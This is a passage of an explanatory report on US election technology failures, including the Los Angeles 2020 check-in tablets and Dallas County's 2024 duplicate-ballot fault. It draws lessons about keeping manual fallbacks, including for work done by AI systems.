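# What election infrastructure failures teach about keeping manual fallbacks for AI systems

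## How an election depends on machines, and what a manual fallback is

A manual fallback is a way for people to keep a process going, at some level, without the automated system that normally runs it. The idea applies to any automated work, including work that organizations now give to artificial intelligence (AI). Elections in the United States provide many documented examples, because computers now handle most of the steps between a voter's registration and the final count, and election day is not postponed for equipment repairs. On November 3, 2026, scanners at polling places across Westchester County, New York, could not accept ballots. Voters marked their paper ballots anyway, and officials were still counting them the next day, according to CBS News' *Ballots in Westchester County being counted after scanner issue on Election Day* (2026).

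### One voter's path from registration to audit

An election first depends on the voter registration database, the state or county list of eligible voters that officials use to make the lists for polling places. Federal law (U.S. Code, *Title 52—Voting and Elections*) requires every state that registers voters to keep one computerized statewide list and treat it as the official list in federal elections. There is no paper copy unless someone prints one. *Preparing for Cyberattacks and Technical Failures* (Cortés, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, advises local offices to download a copy every day before an election and store it offline in case the main system becomes unavailable.

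At the polling place, a poll worker finds the voter on the list and records that the voter has received a ballot. In 2024, about 40% of jurisdictions did this on e-pollbooks, which are tablets or laptops used for check-in, and the rest used paper books, according to *Electronic Poll Books (EPBs) Usage* (2025) by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that supports election offices. Some e-pollbooks stay connected to the registration database, some hold a copy of it and exchange updates with one another, and some work alone. The live connection allows a county to run vote centers, which are polling places open to any voter in the county, because staff at one site can see that a person has already voted at another. The Commission's *Electronic Poll Book Report* (2023) describes some devices that print a form for the voter to sign and others that store an image of a signature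 made on the screen, so check-in may leave no paper at all.

If e-pollbooks fail, poll workers can check in voters with a printed voter list. Training slides from Albemarle County, Virginia, show how this works. The chief officer already has a paper pollbook in 26 sections, one for each initial letter, so two officers can split the alphabet. Each voter who checks in gets a card to take to the ballot table, and voting then continues as normal. Printed lists are harder to use at vote centers, where the list has to cover the whole county. Cortés and colleagues suggest that vote centers keep either spare devices from a different vendor that list every registered voter and stay off the network, or high-speed printers that can produce the list on demand.

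Next the voter needs the right ballot. People in one county live in different districts and vote in different contests, so the county needs different versions of the ballot, called ballot styles. A small polling place can hand out pre-printed ballots from a stack. In a vote center, the e-pollbook may send the voter's style to a ballot-on-demand printer, which prints the ballot at check-in, so a failure at check-in can also stop the supply of ballots. The fallback is a stock of pre-printed ballots. Where there are too many styles to stock, Cortés and colleagues recommend keeping those of the nearest precincts, plus a master copy of every other style and a photocopier. Officials also have to program the scanners in advance to read these ballots.

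Most voters then mark the ballot with a pen. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the share at 69%, and the share using a ballot-marking device at 27%. This device is a touchscreen that prints the voter's choices on paper, often with a barcode that the scanner reads. The remaining 4% vote on machines that record choices electronically and leave no paper record. If a ballot-marking device breaks, most people can use a pen and a pre-printed ballot instead, but a blind voter may be unable to vote privately and without help. Cortés and colleagues therefore want counties to keep spare accessible machines where staff can deliver them quickly.

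The marked ballot goes into a tabulator, also called a ballot scanner, which reads paper ballots and adds up the votes. In 2024, 86.4% of jurisdictions used scanners, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), which summarizes a national survey of election offices. If the scanner fails, voting can continue because the ballots are on paper. The *Glossary* (2017) from Carroll County, Maryland, describes an "emergency ballot compartment", a locked space at the top of the scanner's ballot box for ballots that the machine cannot take. Storing ballots there only postpones the count, which staff can do later with a scanner or, without one, by hand.

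After the polls close, staff print a report from each scanner, and the election office combines the results and posts unofficial totals online. If the results system fails, officials can still add up the printed reports. Poll workers also compare the number of voters who checked in with the number of ballots cast, which can reveal missing ballots but not ballots that a scanner misread.

Audits do that job, and the strongest forms are done by hand. The U.S. Code requires voting systems to produce a permanent paper record that allows a manual audit. In 2024, 40 states and territories audited the machine count after the election, and 17 had a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots that has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported outcome. To draw ballots at random, officials need to know where each one is, so they prepare a ballot manifest. The *Election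 Terminology Glossary* from NIST, the federal standards institute, defines this as a catalog of all the paper ballots and their locations in sequence. Votes cast without paper can't be checked this way. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) reported that 80 jurisdictions in three states still used some paperless machines in 2024, though only one used nothing else.

### Who decides

Counties usually run elections, though in some states cities or townships do. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) counts more than 10,000 local jurisdictions, from towns with a few hundred registered voters to one jurisdiction with over five million. Thousands of separate offices, working within state law and with very different budgets, therefore make many of the decisions about spare ballots and printed lists.

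Nearly 93% of the states, the territories and Washington, DC, require voting systems to be tested and certified. The rules have been looser for electronic pollbooks (e-pollbooks), which poll workers use to check in voters. The federal definition of a voting system covers equipment that defines ballots, casts and counts votes, reports results and keeps the audit trail, but it does not mention looking up voters. In 2022, only 17 states reported a law requiring e-pollbooks to be certified, and several more required it by regulation. The Election Assistance Commission has since started a voluntary federal program to certify them.

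Courts can extend voting hours when a problem has delayed voters. Cambria County, Pennsylvania, got extra hours in 2024 after a software fault stopped its ballot scanning, according to Technical.ly's *Technical issues at the polls hit Pennsylvania, county extends voting hours*. This remedy is limited, because in federal elections anyone who votes because of such an order must use a provisional ballot, and officials must keep those ballots separate. In Dallas County's March 2026 primary, the problem was a change of polling places, not a machine fault. A judge extended the hours, and the Texas Supreme Court then ordered officials to separate the late ballots. The county's Democratic party later dropped its lawsuit, and 1,756 ballots went uncounted, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

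### Emergency ballots and provisional ballots

An emergency ballot is a paper ballot that voters use, or that staff set aside, when equipment fails. The voter's eligibility is not in doubt, so officials can count the ballot as soon as they have a working scanner. Officials keep a provisional ballot apart until they confirm that the voter was eligible. Federal law gives people the right to a provisional ballot if their name is missing from the voter list or an official disputes their eligibility. The voter signs a statement of eligibility, the local office investigates, and the vote counts if the office finds that the voter was eligible under state law.

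Whether a polling place needs emergency or provisional ballots depends on what broke. If a scanner or ballot printer fails, staff can still confirm who is eligible, so emergency ballots are enough. If the e-pollbooks fail and there is no printed list, staff cannot confirm eligibility, and provisional ballots may be all they can safely hand out. Each provisional ballot creates work for the election office in the following days and carries some risk of not being counted.

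Confusing emergency ballots with provisional ballots can lead to lost votes even when a polling place has the right paper. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Directive Concerning the Use, Implementation and Operation of Electronic Voting Systems* (2023) lets counties use surplus provisional ballots as emergency ballots. Counties must keep these ballots separate from real provisional ballots and treat them as regular votes, and may not reject one because its envelope lacks information that a provisional ballot would need.

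### Outages and silent failures

In an outage, the system stops, and everyone at the polling place can see it. Most outages are small. Walker (2025), in *Voting machines rarely malfunction during Pa. elections, new data show*, found only scattered malfunctions in Pennsylvania's recent elections, and they rarely affected anyone's ability to vote.

A silent failure is a fault that gives wrong results while the system appears to work. Staff have no reason to switch to the fallback, even if they have plenty of emergency ballots. To detect the fault, someone has to compare the machine's output with a record that does not depend on the machine, such as hand-marked ballots. Printouts from a ballot-marking device are weaker evidence, because they help only if voters read them before casting them.

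One voter's complaint is not enough to tell whether the machine or the voter was at fault. In October 2026 Stella Parton, a sister of the singer Dolly Parton, said that a touchscreen machine in Nashville had recorded the wrong choice three times. Tennessee officials concluded that she had most likely kept touching the wrong part of the screen, according to *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (Nissenbaum, 2026). Cortés and colleagues advise election offices to log every complaint and compare them across polling places, because the same complaint from many sites is a much better sign of a real fault.

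### Five questions to ask of a fallback

A county's written plan can include a fallback that turns out to be useless on election day. Five questions help explain why some fallbacks work and others do not.

1. Does the fallback exist at the site? Durham County, North Carolina, had to print paper pollbooks and deliver them after its e-pollbooks went wrong in 2016, which delayed voting by more than an hour and a half. Cortés and colleagues argue that the county could have avoided the delay by sending the books out beforehand. In 2019 they found that only 11 states and Washington, DC, formally required paper backups for e-pollbooks.

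2. Is it independent of what failed? A common-cause failure is one fault that disables both a system and its backup. A spare tablet with the same software is exposed to one. So is a printed list, if the error was already in the database when the office printed it. The risk can also cross county lines, since one company, KNOWiNK, accounted for 61% of the commercial e-pollbook use that jurisdictions reported in 2024. Pennsylvania applies the principle to recounts, which counties must do by hand or on a different type of machine from the one that made the first count.

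3. How much volume can it carry? This depends on the minimum service, the part of the process that must continue during an outage, with the volume and speed it needs. For places that do not normally use pre-printed ballots, Cortés and colleagues recommend enough emergency ballots for two to three hours of peak voting, which buys time for repairs or a delivery. Their figure comes from a survey in which 35 to 45% of voters in a typical state arrived during the busiest three hours. They multiplied that range by 90%, in expectation of record turnout in 2020, and settled on ballots for 35% of registered voters. A precinct with 2,000 registered voters would thus need 700, which would not last through an outage of a whole day. Pennsylvania law contains no formula for the number, only an obligation to supply enough, so the Pennsylvania Department of State (2024) offers best-practice guidance instead.

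4. Who may switch to it, and on what signal? In 2008 Pennsylvania directed polling places to use emergency paper ballots only when every voting machine in a precinct had failed. Over 90% of Philadelphia's precincts had two machines or fewer, so a precinct could lose half its capacity and still have to keep voters in line for the one machine left. A federal judge ordered the state to offer paper once half the machines were down, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Preparing for Voting-Machine Failure* (2023) recounts. The state's current directive keeps the 50% threshold for machines that both mark and count ballots. Where voters feed paper into a separate scanner, the signal is the failure of every scanner in the precinct, and poll workers must then let voters drop their ballots into a secure container.

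5. Do staff know how to use it? American elections had 772,433 poll workers in 2024, about eight for each voting location, and many of them do the job only a few days a year. Cortés and colleagues warn that poor training can lead staff to turn voters away or let ineligible people vote, and they want poll workers to learn when a voter should get a regular ballot and when a provisional one. Long stretches without trouble can make this harder through deskilling, the loss of people's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over.

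The same questions arise when AI does the work. An AI system can also stop, its supplier can withdraw it, or it can keep running but give wrong answers, and the people who depend on it may still need the work done that day. Whether they can do it themselves depends on what backup they have, whether that backup relies on the same system, how much work it can handle, who decides to switch, and whether anyone remembers how to do the work.

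## Los Angeles County, 2020: check-in tablets without a printed voter list

For the presidential primary of March 3, 2020, Los Angeles County replaced its neighborhood polling places with more than 970 vote centers, some of which opened ten days early. Poll workers checked in voters on PollPads, which are iPads running KNOWiNK software, and voters then marked their ballots on a touchscreen device. The county had no printed voter lists in reserve. On the last day of voting, check-in slowed so much that people waited for hours. The board of supervisors, which had spent $300 million on the new system, moved to demand an explanation within 45 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County supervisors want answers to widespread voting problems* (2020). The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk, which runs the county's elections, responded with its *VSAP Board Report* (2020),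 and the county hired a consulting firm, Slalom, to make a separate assessment.

The county had little warning of long waits during the first ten days of voting. Only 27% of in-person voters came then, and 96% of those who answered the county's survey had waited half an hour or less. The other 73%, about 729,000 people, came on the last day. Over the whole period, 15% of voters reported waiting more than two hours, and on the last day 10% reported more than three. In an exit poll by Loyola Marymount University students, 78% of voters had waited 20 minutes or less, but the students stopped interviewing when the polls closed at 8 p.m. and missed everyone still in line.

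The touchscreens took some of the blame at first. A county spokesman said that about a fifth of them had not worked properly, the Washington Post (2020) reported. The county later counted 1,297 machines, or 5.6%, withdrawn because of a faulty printer gear. *Los Angeles County Vote Center Observation Report, 2020 March Primary* (Alvarez, Guth and colleagues, 2020) describes visits to 35 vote centers, where many touchscreens stood idle while lines formed at the check-in tables.

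### How the tablets synchronized

Each PollPad held a copy of the county's voter list and kept it current through ePulse, a central database run by KNOWiNK. When a poll worker checked in a voter, the tablet stored the record. At a set interval, it sent its stored records to ePulse and fetched every change from the rest of the county, including other check-ins, new addresses and mail ballots the elections office had received.

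The amount of data each tablet had to fetch therefore depended on turnout in the whole county, even at a small site. About 729,000 voters over 13 hours is roughly 56,000 an hour, so a tablet that synchronized every ten minutes had to take in about 9,000 check-ins each time, while its own poll worker dealt with a handful of people. Slalom's *Summary of Findings from the Independent Assessment* (2020) concluded that this design used a lot of the tablets' processing power just when most voters were checking in, and that nobody had adequately tested the system for a county of this size. Screens lagged, froze and sometimes crashed, most noticeably when voters signed.

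Two settings made things worse. The tablets had been tested with two minutes between synchronizations, but the interval changed to ten on the first weekend of early voting. KNOWiNK had suggested this because of a bug in the function for adding voters. To prevent double voting, a tablet also printed a provisional code on every ballot if it had not finished synchronizing within the last 15 minutes. The longer interval gave a tablet one chance to update before that limit, with about five minutes to finish, instead of about seven chances. On the afternoon of March 3 the limit went up to 30 minutes, but many tablets still missed it.

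Spare tablets did not help much. Poll workers had left some of them switched off during the quiet days before March 3, so that day these had to download up to ten days of changes before anyone could use them. Some took more than two hours, and others never finished. Of the 7,002 tablets the county distributed, 2,108 did not check in a single voter. About 169 others stopped synchronizing between the morning and 5 p.m., just before the after-work rush.

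### Searching 5.5 million names

Poll workers could scan the barcode on a voter's sample ballot to bring up the voter's record at once, but they had to search by name for anyone who hadn't brought one. After a smaller election in November 2019, the county realized that first and last names were not enough to pick out one person among 5.5 million, so it added house number and street name to the search. Days before early voting began, staff found that searches using the new fields were unreliable, so the county removed them and changed the training.

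A search could then bring up hundreds of people. Alvarez and colleagues describe workers typing the first three letters of each name, which returned dozens of records for one of the researchers. If a worker could not find a voter, the voter had to register again on the spot, which took longer than a normal check-in. Because of another bug, some voters who changed their party at check-in received a ballot code that the touchscreen rejected, and they had to go back to the check-in table.

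### The dispute over the network

On election day, the county's spokesman told the Washington Post that network problems at multiple sites had interfered with the pollbooks. LAist reported that it was unclear whether the iPads or the internet connections in some buildings were at fault. The state's voter database had connection trouble in 15 counties, but not in Los Angeles County.

The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk later ruled out bandwidth as a constraint. AT&T, which monitored the network, found that typical use stayed below two megabits per second and that even the spikes, when staff switched on extra tablets, did not reach capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County primary voting was plagued with technology flaws* covered the county's findings in June but attributed the delays to "slow digital communication links", while also quoting the county's statement that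 bandwidth was ample.

The county was probably right that most of the trouble came from the software and the tablets. *Preliminary Evaluation of Los Angeles County Vote Center Performance* (Alvarez, Guth and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of provisional ballots varied widely between tablets in the same building. A slow connection to the building should have affected them all. Some sites did have real connection failures, though. The observers saw tablets that could not connect to routers, routers without a power outlet, and at least one site where check-in was entirely offline. AT&T was also partly judging its own work, because it had checked the vote centers' connections before the election.

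### How slow check-in becomes a long line

Check-in capacity is the number of tablets multiplied by the number of voters each can handle in an hour. In a made-up example, a vote center has five tablets and 120 voters arrive every hour. At 1.5 minutes a voter, the tablets can serve 200 people an hour and there is hardly any line. At 4 minutes they can serve only 75, so the line grows by 45 people an hour. After four hours 180 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait 2.4 hours.

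In this example, the line starts to grow once check-in takes more than 2.5 minutes. Below that, a slower tablet barely affects the wait, which helps explain why the same equipment caused no complaints during early voting. If arrivals fall to 40 an hour after the rush, the five tablets need another five hours to clear the line. Losing one tablet during the rush cuts capacity to 60 an hour, and the wait for someone who joins the line four hours in rises to four hours.

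The county's records fit this pattern. At vote centers with one working tablet in the evening, the last voter checked in an average of about 140 minutes after the polls closed. At those with five working tablets, the average was about 60 minutes.

In this example, a manual method used alongside the slow tablets would have to check in 45 people an hour to stop the line from growing. That is the difference between the number of people arriving each hour and the number the tablets can handle.

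### Why help did not arrive

Poll workers who ran into trouble had to phone for help. The county had estimated that its IT help desk needed 70 agents, but it had 26. In late January the county had cut the time for setting up vote centers from ten days to four and moved help desk staff to that work, and many staff left. On March 3 the help desk received 1,578 calls and answered about 80% of them. Some callers waited up to an hour in the general queue.

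A separate desk for questions about procedure did much worse, answering 35% of its 3,476 calls. In earlier elections, poll workers had called one of several numbers, depending on their district, and 40 operators shared the calls. In 2020 the county gave everyone a single number, and the phone system allowed only 26 people to log in to it. Another 33 staff were on lines with far fewer calls and could not switch over. Nobody had forecast the number of calls.

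Slalom describes the shortage differently, reporting 18 call-system licenses for 40 IT agents. The county places the shortage at the procedures desk, where operators had 18 of the 26 logins and supervisors had 8. The reports may describe the same problem, and both found that people who could have answered calls had no way to do so.

The elections office also could not easily tell where the lines were. Staff were supposed to hand the last person in line a card with the time on it, collect it at check-in and enter the wait in ePulse. Only 54% of locations ever recorded a wait, and the recorded times look wrong. The researchers were told the times are in milliseconds, which would mean no recorded wait was longer than three minutes.

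### Provisional ballots and lost turnout

With no paper list, the fallback was the provisional ballot. This was a weak fallback because the tablet normally printed the code that made a ballot provisional, so a frozen tablet could delay provisional voters too. Checking in a provisional voter also took longer than checking in a regular one. When voters did not want a provisional ballot, some poll workers waited for the tablet to finish synchronizing, which held up the line.

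The county issued 79,160 provisional ballots, 8% of all in-person ballots. That was far fewer than the 271,318 issued in the 2016 primary, because voters could no longer go to the wrong polling place. Alvarez and colleagues found that about 61% of provisional voters were registering on the spot and would have voted provisionally anyway. For 79% of the rest, the recorded reason was "PollPad Offline", so about 25,000 people probably got a provisional ballot only because a tablet had not updated.

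Other people left without voting. Cowan and Keene (2020) saw a couple of voters leave a line in which one man had waited two hours, and a Beverly Hills councilman told ABC7 that people were walking away from waits of up to three hours (*California primary*). The Public Policy Institute of California's *Voting Problems in March May Have Discouraged Some LA Voters* (2020) estimated the effect on turnout by comparing two parts of the county. State law required counties with vote centers to mail every voter a ballot, but Los Angeles had permission to postpone this in most of its area. Turnout fell by 4.0% from the 2016 primary in that area and by 0.3% where the county mailed every voter a ballot.

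A mailed ballot might raise turnout even where there are no lines, so this gap alone does not prove that the lines kept people away. PPIC also looked at voters registered as preferring to vote in person. In the rest of California, their turnout was 3.6% higher in counties that had adopted the new law than in the others. Within Los Angeles County, the gap between the two areas was 6.7%. The extra three points are reasonable evidence that the failure reduced turnout, but the two parts of the county may differ in other ways, and the counties used for comparison had kept their neighborhood polling places.

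### What a printed list could have done

Politico, in an article excerpted on Election Law Blog, reported that because the county had no paper copies of the voter list, poll workers could not check people in when the tablets failed. *Electronic Poll Book Use in the United States* (2020), by the election technology organization Verified Voting, recommends paper lists at every in-person polling location so that voting can continue. The case for paper is strong in a precinct with 2,000 voters, but at vote centers the list's size and age are problems, as is the risk of double voting.

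Assuming 50 names a page and double-sided printing, a list of 5.5 million voters would take 55,000 sheets, or 110 reams, for each vote center, and about 54 million sheets for all of them. A list of only the surrounding precincts would be much smaller, but its usefulness would depend on how far people travel to vote.

The list would also be out of date. If the county had printed it before early voting, it would have missed about 266,000 people who voted in person in the first ten days, as well as new registrations and mail ballots received since then. Georgia had this problem on a smaller scale. The state already required paper lists at precincts, but they did not show who had already voted, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. In 2020, federal judge Amy Totenberg ordered the state to provide each polling place with at least one paper list updated at the end of early voting, according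 to Courthouse News. She called the updated lists "at least a modicum of the voting backup plan", GPB's *Judge Orders Backup Paper Voter Lists For Every Georgia Polling Place* reported. A federal appeals court put the order on hold before the election.

Totenberg's remedy suits precincts, where each voter has only one place to vote on election day. A list that is correct when the polls open stays correct if workers mark off each voter. At a vote center, the list becomes incomplete as soon as somebody votes at another site. Officials can't identify and remove a voter's ballot once it is in the box, so they must either check for double voting first or keep the ballot apart. A printed list at a Los Angeles vote center would therefore still have led to many provisional ballots, but it could have confirmed that a person was registered and which ballot they should get, and it would have kept working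 when a tablet froze.

The touchscreens also needed a code that the PollPad printed on the ballot, so a poll worker who found a voter on a paper list would still have needed either a tablet to print the code or ballots that voters could mark with a pen. In 2024, Dallas and Apache counties had related trouble with check-in tablets that also selected each voter's ballot. Chester County, Pennsylvania, later had printed lists with wrong data.

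The tablets already held the whole voter list and could search it without a connection. When their data was more than 15 minutes old, they lost only the ability to check whether someone had voted elsewhere very recently. As a fallback, vote centers could have tablets stop fetching updates during a rush and issue provisional ballots quickly. This would have helped with the slow screens, though not with the faulty search. Vote centers would then need paper mainly for tablets that do not work at all.

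### What the rules ask for

Use of e-pollbooks grew from 829 local jurisdictions in 23 states in 2008 to 2,271 in 40 states in 2022, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. Backup rules have not kept up with this growth. Verified Voting cites a 2018 Brennan Center survey in which half of the 34 states then using e-pollbooks required a paper backup in every polling place when voting began. That is more than Cortés and colleagues found a year later, perhaps because the two counts define a requirement differently. Georgia has such a rule, but its example shows that a required list can still lack the information poll workers need.

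The Election Assistance Commission's *EPB Master Requirements* (2023), a draft for the voluntary federal program, covers electronic poll book functions such as looking up voters across precincts, updating voting records in real time and producing the information that activates a ballot. In comments on the voluntary requirements, Verified Voting said it understood the provision on lost connections to require manufacturers to document how the device protects its data and catches up after the connection returns, but not to show that voters can still check in while the connection is down. Texas requires manufacturers to show this, and Verified Voting suggested that the Commission consider a similar rule in future.

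Even the Texas rule would not have caught the main fault in Los Angeles, where the network was mostly up but the tablets were too busy to use it well. Catching it would require a test that simulates a full day's check-ins across the county and measures how long one voter's check-in takes at the busiest hour. The county included a version of this test in its plan. Before the state approved the revised software, KNOWiNK had to run it with 20 check-in clerks while thousands of transactions synchronized, using the March election as the baseline.

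### What Los Angeles changed

The county's April 2020 plan also called for at least five tablets at every vote center, all switched on every morning, a working address search, and a barcode that voters could show on their phones. It did not include printed voter lists.

Before the November election, the county also mailed a ballot to every registered voter, which the supervisors had ordered during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Voting Solutions for All People Final Report*, 79% of voters voted with mailed ballots, compared with 54% in March. The county opened 791 vote centers, each with at least one technician, and hired a telecommunications company to run the help desk. It also kept more than 20 trucks of replacement equipment ready to use if 25% of one type of equipment failed at a site.

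None of the trucks had to go out for an emergency. Politico, excerpted on Election Law Blog (2021), reported that the November election had no major problems. The changes reduced the number of people at the check-in tables and gave the staff more tablets and more help. Because check-in worked, nobody learned how well a vote center would operate if its tablets stopped working again.

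## Dallas and Apache counties, 2024: check-in tablets that also chose the ballot

Slow tablets delayed voters in Los Angeles, but most could vote normally once they had checked in. In the November 2024 general election, check-in faults in Dallas County, Texas, and Apache County, Arizona, also affected the ballots. Both counties printed ballots on demand. When a poll worker found a voter on the e-pollbook, the tablet selected the ballot with the contests for the voter's address and signaled a printer to produce it.

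As a result, a fault in the tablet or its connection to the printer could leave a site with no ballots or a voter with the wrong one. Apache County ran short of ballots, and Dallas County handed out wrong ones.

### Dallas: frozen screens and extra ballots

The Dallas tablets ran ExpressPoll, a program from the voting machine company Election Systems & Software (ES&S). In a normal check-in, the worker confirmed the voter's identity and ballot style, the voter signed, and the worker pressed "accept" to print the ballot, according to Votebeat's *Electronic pollbook decertification in Texas leaves counties scrambling for solutions*. On the first day of early voting in October, the screens seemed to freeze after the signature. The tablets were still processing the request but didn't show it, so workers pressed "accept" again. Each press sent another copy of the same ballot to the printer.

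The people next in line received the extra copies. Suppose a voter from precinct A checks in and the worker presses three times. The printer produces three A ballots. The voter takes one, and the next two voters, from precincts B and C, get the others. The B ballot then goes to the fourth person. If workers keep handing out ballots in the order they print, each later voter gets the ballot meant for the person two places ahead until somebody notices the extra sheets. This mattered in Dallas County because voters could use any site, so people next to each other in line could need different ballots. It would not have mattered at a neighborhood polling place with a single ballot style.

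Dallas County found that 3,966 people had voted on ballots for the wrong precinct, according to GovTech's *Texas County Works to Secure Software Ahead of May Election*. Those people could not vote in some of their own congressional races, state house races or local propositions, or they voted in contests outside their districts.

ES&S supplied a workaround on the first day of early voting. An ES&S manager told county commissioners that it made the tablet show a different page while processing, so that workers would stop tapping, but acknowledged that the fault remained (GovTech, *Dallas County Commissioners Demand Election Software Fix from Vendor*, 2024).

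### Why nobody noticed

KERA's *Dallas County election equipment vendor blamed for voting problems* (2024) reports that neither clerks nor voters realized that people were getting ballots meant for the person ahead of them. The wrong ballots were genuine Dallas County ballots with the same presidential and statewide contests. They differed in district races that many voters could not name in advance. Scanners at vote centers have to accept every ballot style in the county, so they would not reject a ballot for being the wrong style.

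Comparing total ballots with total voters could not reveal the mistake either, because each person still cast one ballot. To find wrong ballots, officials have to compare how many people from each precinct checked in with how many of that precinct's ballots the scanners read. Even that gives only a minimum number of wrong ballots, because a precinct A voter with a B ballot and a precinct B voter with an A ballot cancel each other out.

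ES&S and the county disagreed about the cause. Jeb Cameron, an ES&S executive, took "full responsibility for the usability of the system" but told Votebeat that the software had not assigned anyone the wrong ballot style, and that poll workers could check the style before handing over each ballot. Heider Garcia, the county's elections administrator, called it a software defect that no amount of training could fully have prevented. Cameron was right that the tablet chose the correct style for each voter, but it stayed blank while it printed, which invited workers to press again, and they had no warning that the next sheet in the tray might belong to someone else. Texas officials sided with Garcia and later listed issuing correct ballots among the functions the system had failed to perform.

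A voter who spots the wrong ballot before casting it can hand it back, and the worker marks it as spoiled and issues another. Officials can't trace a cast ballot to its voter, so a full list of the 3,966 names would not have told them which ballots to remove, and letting those people vote again would have counted many of their choices twice. Garcia said no contest was close enough for the wrong ballots to have changed the winner. In a closer contest, officials would have had no way to work out the correct result.

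It is also uncertain how many voters caught the error in time. In a letter to the Texas Secretary of State, the county's Republican party, Dallas GOP (2025), complained that the elections department had not accurately recorded the number of spoiled and reissued ballots. The party often criticizes the department, but an accurate count would be useful because a sudden rise in spoiled ballots at several sites might have been the earliest sign that the printers were producing the wrong ones.

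### Counting people against ballots at DeSoto

Texas counties must reconcile check-ins against ballots in every election. They take the number of voters on their lists, subtract rejected mail and provisional ballots, and compare the result with the number of ballots counted. Small gaps are normal because a few people check in and leave without voting. Dallas County's *Election Reconciliation* (2024) lists 75,137 in-person voters and 75,130 in-person ballots for May 2024. In neighboring Tarrant County, the gap in early in-person voting that November was 316 out of 636,720, or 0.05%, according to its *Election Reconciliation* (2024).

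In May 2024, Dallas County had 60 more ballots than voters. It had 67 more mail ballots than the records accounted for and seven fewer in-person ballots, so the two discrepancies partly cancelled out. A county that checks only the total could miss a real problem at one site if another kind of voting is off in the opposite direction.

Dallas staff found much larger gaps during the November election. After the first day of early voting, the numbers did not match at three locations, and within three days staff had rescanned ballots from 19 of the 71 early voting sites, KERA reported. On election night, the counts for three of the 19 still differed substantially from what the polling places had reported. Texas law requires officials to count the paper again when the two counts differ by more than three votes, a county attorney told the court, according to the Dallas Express. The boxes were sealed,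 so Garcia had to ask a judge for permission to open them. In the county's petition, the Dallas Express found differences of 329 votes at a church in Dallas, 115 at one in Richardson and 144 at Disciple Central Community Church in DeSoto.

The county attributed the differences at the Dallas and Richardson sites to probable user error and reconciled them. At DeSoto, a difference of 190 remained among about 17,800 voters, or 1.1%, about 20 times Tarrant's rate for early voting. Tarrant was also 190 ballots short on election day, but among 162,761 voters countywide. Rates vary more at a single site than across a county, but it is hard to believe that 190 people at one church checked in and then left without voting.

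Garcia said that a tablet that froze and restarted might not have saved the last voter's check-in. This explanation does not fit KERA's figures very well. Lost check-ins would leave fewer recorded voters than ballots, but KERA described about 17,800 voters and 17,600 ballots. Either KERA reversed the figures or something else caused at least part of the gap. The following April, the Dallas GOP was still complaining that the county's ballot board had been unable to reconcile the scanner count with the e-pollbooks. Reconciliation showed officials which site had a problem and roughly how big it was, but not what caused it.

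Reconciliation also caught the smaller of the two problems, so the county went to court over 190 votes at one church. But the nearly 4,000 wrong ballots would have passed the same test.

Crystal Chism, a DeSoto council member, told the Garland Journal that she did not learn of the defective pollbooks until a commissioners' meeting on November 19. At that meeting, the county judge, who leads the commissioners, asked Garcia whether to certify the results, and Garcia said yes.

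### Texas withdraws the software

On December 23, 2024, the state decertified ExpressPoll 7.2.6.3. The Texas Secretary of State (2024) wrote to ES&S that several counties had reported unresponsive tablets, wrong ballot styles and unsaved check-ins. The tablets also generally failed to warn poll workers about errors. The letter listed ten certification standards the system had failed. One required a tablet to let workers verify that it was working correctly and recording voters properly, which workers need to be able to do when a tablet can fail without warning.

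ES&S had also missed a reporting deadline. Texas requires pollbook companies to notify the state in writing within two hours of learning of an incident that affects their system during an election. The state heard from the counties instead, and ES&S wrote only after officials asked. Prompt notice could have warned other counties with the same software during early voting. In December the company said that five or six other large Texas counties had had the same problem, as had New York and New Jersey. In January another ES&S executive said that the company had no pollbook customers in New York and doubted that anyone elsewhere had received a wrong ballot. Votebeat found problems on a much smaller scale in Rockwall, Victoria and Angelina counties. A smaller county could easily have given a few voters the wrong ballot without noticing.

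Texas had tested versions of ExpressPoll since 2020, most recently in August 2024. Examiners checked each function with a database of fictional voters, but they did not test the tablets under the conditions of a high-turnout election. Los Angeles County's tablets had also gone into use without such a test. After the failure, Texas officials said they would add tests for long periods of heavy use.

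Dallas County also had earlier warnings about its pollbooks. In its *Final Report on Audit of 2020 General Election in Texas*, the Texas Secretary of State's office described multiple pollbook problems there in 2020, verified that they had affected 188 voters, and noted that the elections department had lost several experienced staff.

More than 60 counties had to find another way to check in voters before the local elections of May 3, 2025. Most had reported no trouble with the software, but they lost it at the same time as Dallas. Organizations that depend on AI could also lose a supplier to a government order.

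One option was to wait for ES&S, which planned to submit an update on March 3 and expected the state's review to take three weeks. Staff would then install it on Dallas County's 4,500 tablets in the last week of March and test them the week after, according to HPPR's *Election vendor could be cut off if software problem not fixed quickly* (2025). That schedule left about two weeks before early voting began on April 21. In December, Garcia had been dismayed to learn that ES&S had not yet asked Texas about emergency certification.

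The other option was to switch to one of four other companies with state-approved e-pollbooks. Commissioners would have to approve a contract by February 4 to leave time for delivery and training. Garcia estimated the cost at up to $3 million, and the state offered grants for 80% of the cost of switching. Chism preferred to keep ES&S through May because she did not want to try an unfamiliar system in an election that mattered to DeSoto. Garcia thought it too risky to count on the update and began taking bids from other companies.

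Garcia also said there was no scenario in which Dallas County could run an election without e-pollbooks. Rockwall County, with nearly 90,000 registered voters, was preparing for the possibility of using spreadsheets or printed lists. At 50 names a page on double-sided paper, Rockwall's list would fill about 900 sheets, while the list of Dallas County's 1.43 million or so registered voters would fill about 14,300 sheets at every vote center. Rockwall could fall back on paper if it had to, but Dallas County had come to depend on a product that the state could withdraw within months of an election.

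### Apache County: no printers at 6:27 a.m.

The Navajo Nation, the country's largest Native American reservation, takes up the northern half of Apache County, a long strip of northeastern Arizona. The county had 52,392 registered voters and 44 precincts in July 2024. The Navajo Nation had sued the county in 2020 and 2022 over polling places that opened late.

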